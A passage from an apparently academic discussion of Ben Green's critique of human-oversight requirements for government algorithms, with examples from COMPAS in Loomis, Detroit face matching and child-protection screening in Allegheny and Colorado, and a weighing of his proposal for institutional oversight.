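Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined about 40 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

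He argues that all of them depend on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well. Much of the research he reviews suggests otherwise. People defer to bad advice, override good advice and let a score change how they weigh their aims. Telling officials to use their judgment doesn't enable them to spot a tool's errors, and neither does explaining its output.

Green also claims that ineffective oversight does harm of its own. Suppose an agency wants a tool that critics consider biased. If the tool decided alone, the agency would have to show that it was accurate and fair enough. If the agency adds a reviewer, it can answer that a person always decides. The tool's faults then seem less serious, and the agency adopts it, but the reviewer fails to correct them. When someone is hurt, the vendor blames the reviewer, and the agency can say that she should have used her discretion.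 On this view, a town would sometimes be safer with no oversight policy, because the agency would then have to justify the tool itself.

*Loomis* illustrates the argument. The Wisconsin court recognised serious doubts about COMPAS but permitted its use, trusting that judges who read a warning would give the scores the right weight, though it had no evidence that such warnings work. In Detroit, too, the promise that officers would verify every match made it easier to defend software that was too unreliable to use alone.

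Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead of reliance on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all for the decision in question. If it plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also have to show evidence that they can, preferably from experiments with the actual tool and the kind of staff who will use it. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. The agency would thus bear the burden of proof before anyone gets hurt, instead of a claimant bearing it afterwards.

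Green's generalisation that people can't perform oversight is too strong, and the best evidence against it comes from child protection. Hotline workers in Allegheny County often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low, and in Colorado children came to less harm when screening teams could see the score. Reviewers can perform oversight in at least some offices where they have information the tool lacks and are free to disagree with it. If a legislature abandoned human review because bail judges do it badly, it could also lose the useful review that hotline workers provide.

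This reply weakens Green's diagnosis more than his remedy. The Colorado county is the kind of agency that could satisfy him, since it tested the tool with its own staff in a randomised trial. But the trial involved real families, and most of what we know about the tool's effects comes from it. Agencies could never collect convincing field evidence if they needed it before using a tool on anyone. A sensible version of Green's proposal would let an agency run a limited trial with public approval and require it to stop if the results were poor.

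Public approval has its own weaknesses. Voters may care little about families in the child-protection system, and a council may approve a popular policing tool on little evidence. Democratic review also suits private banks poorly, because a regulator would have to stand in for the public. And people reviewing a whole system look at averages, so they could find that our loan officer reads nothing, or that a line-up of lookalikes proves little, but not that one applicant's score includes somebody else's debt.

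To catch a wrong score, someone has to look at the applicant's file. Experience from before the tool was introduced probably helped Allegheny's hotline workers when the tool's scores were wrong. A county that keeps human review to catch such errors would also have to keep training new workers to read a family's history without the score.
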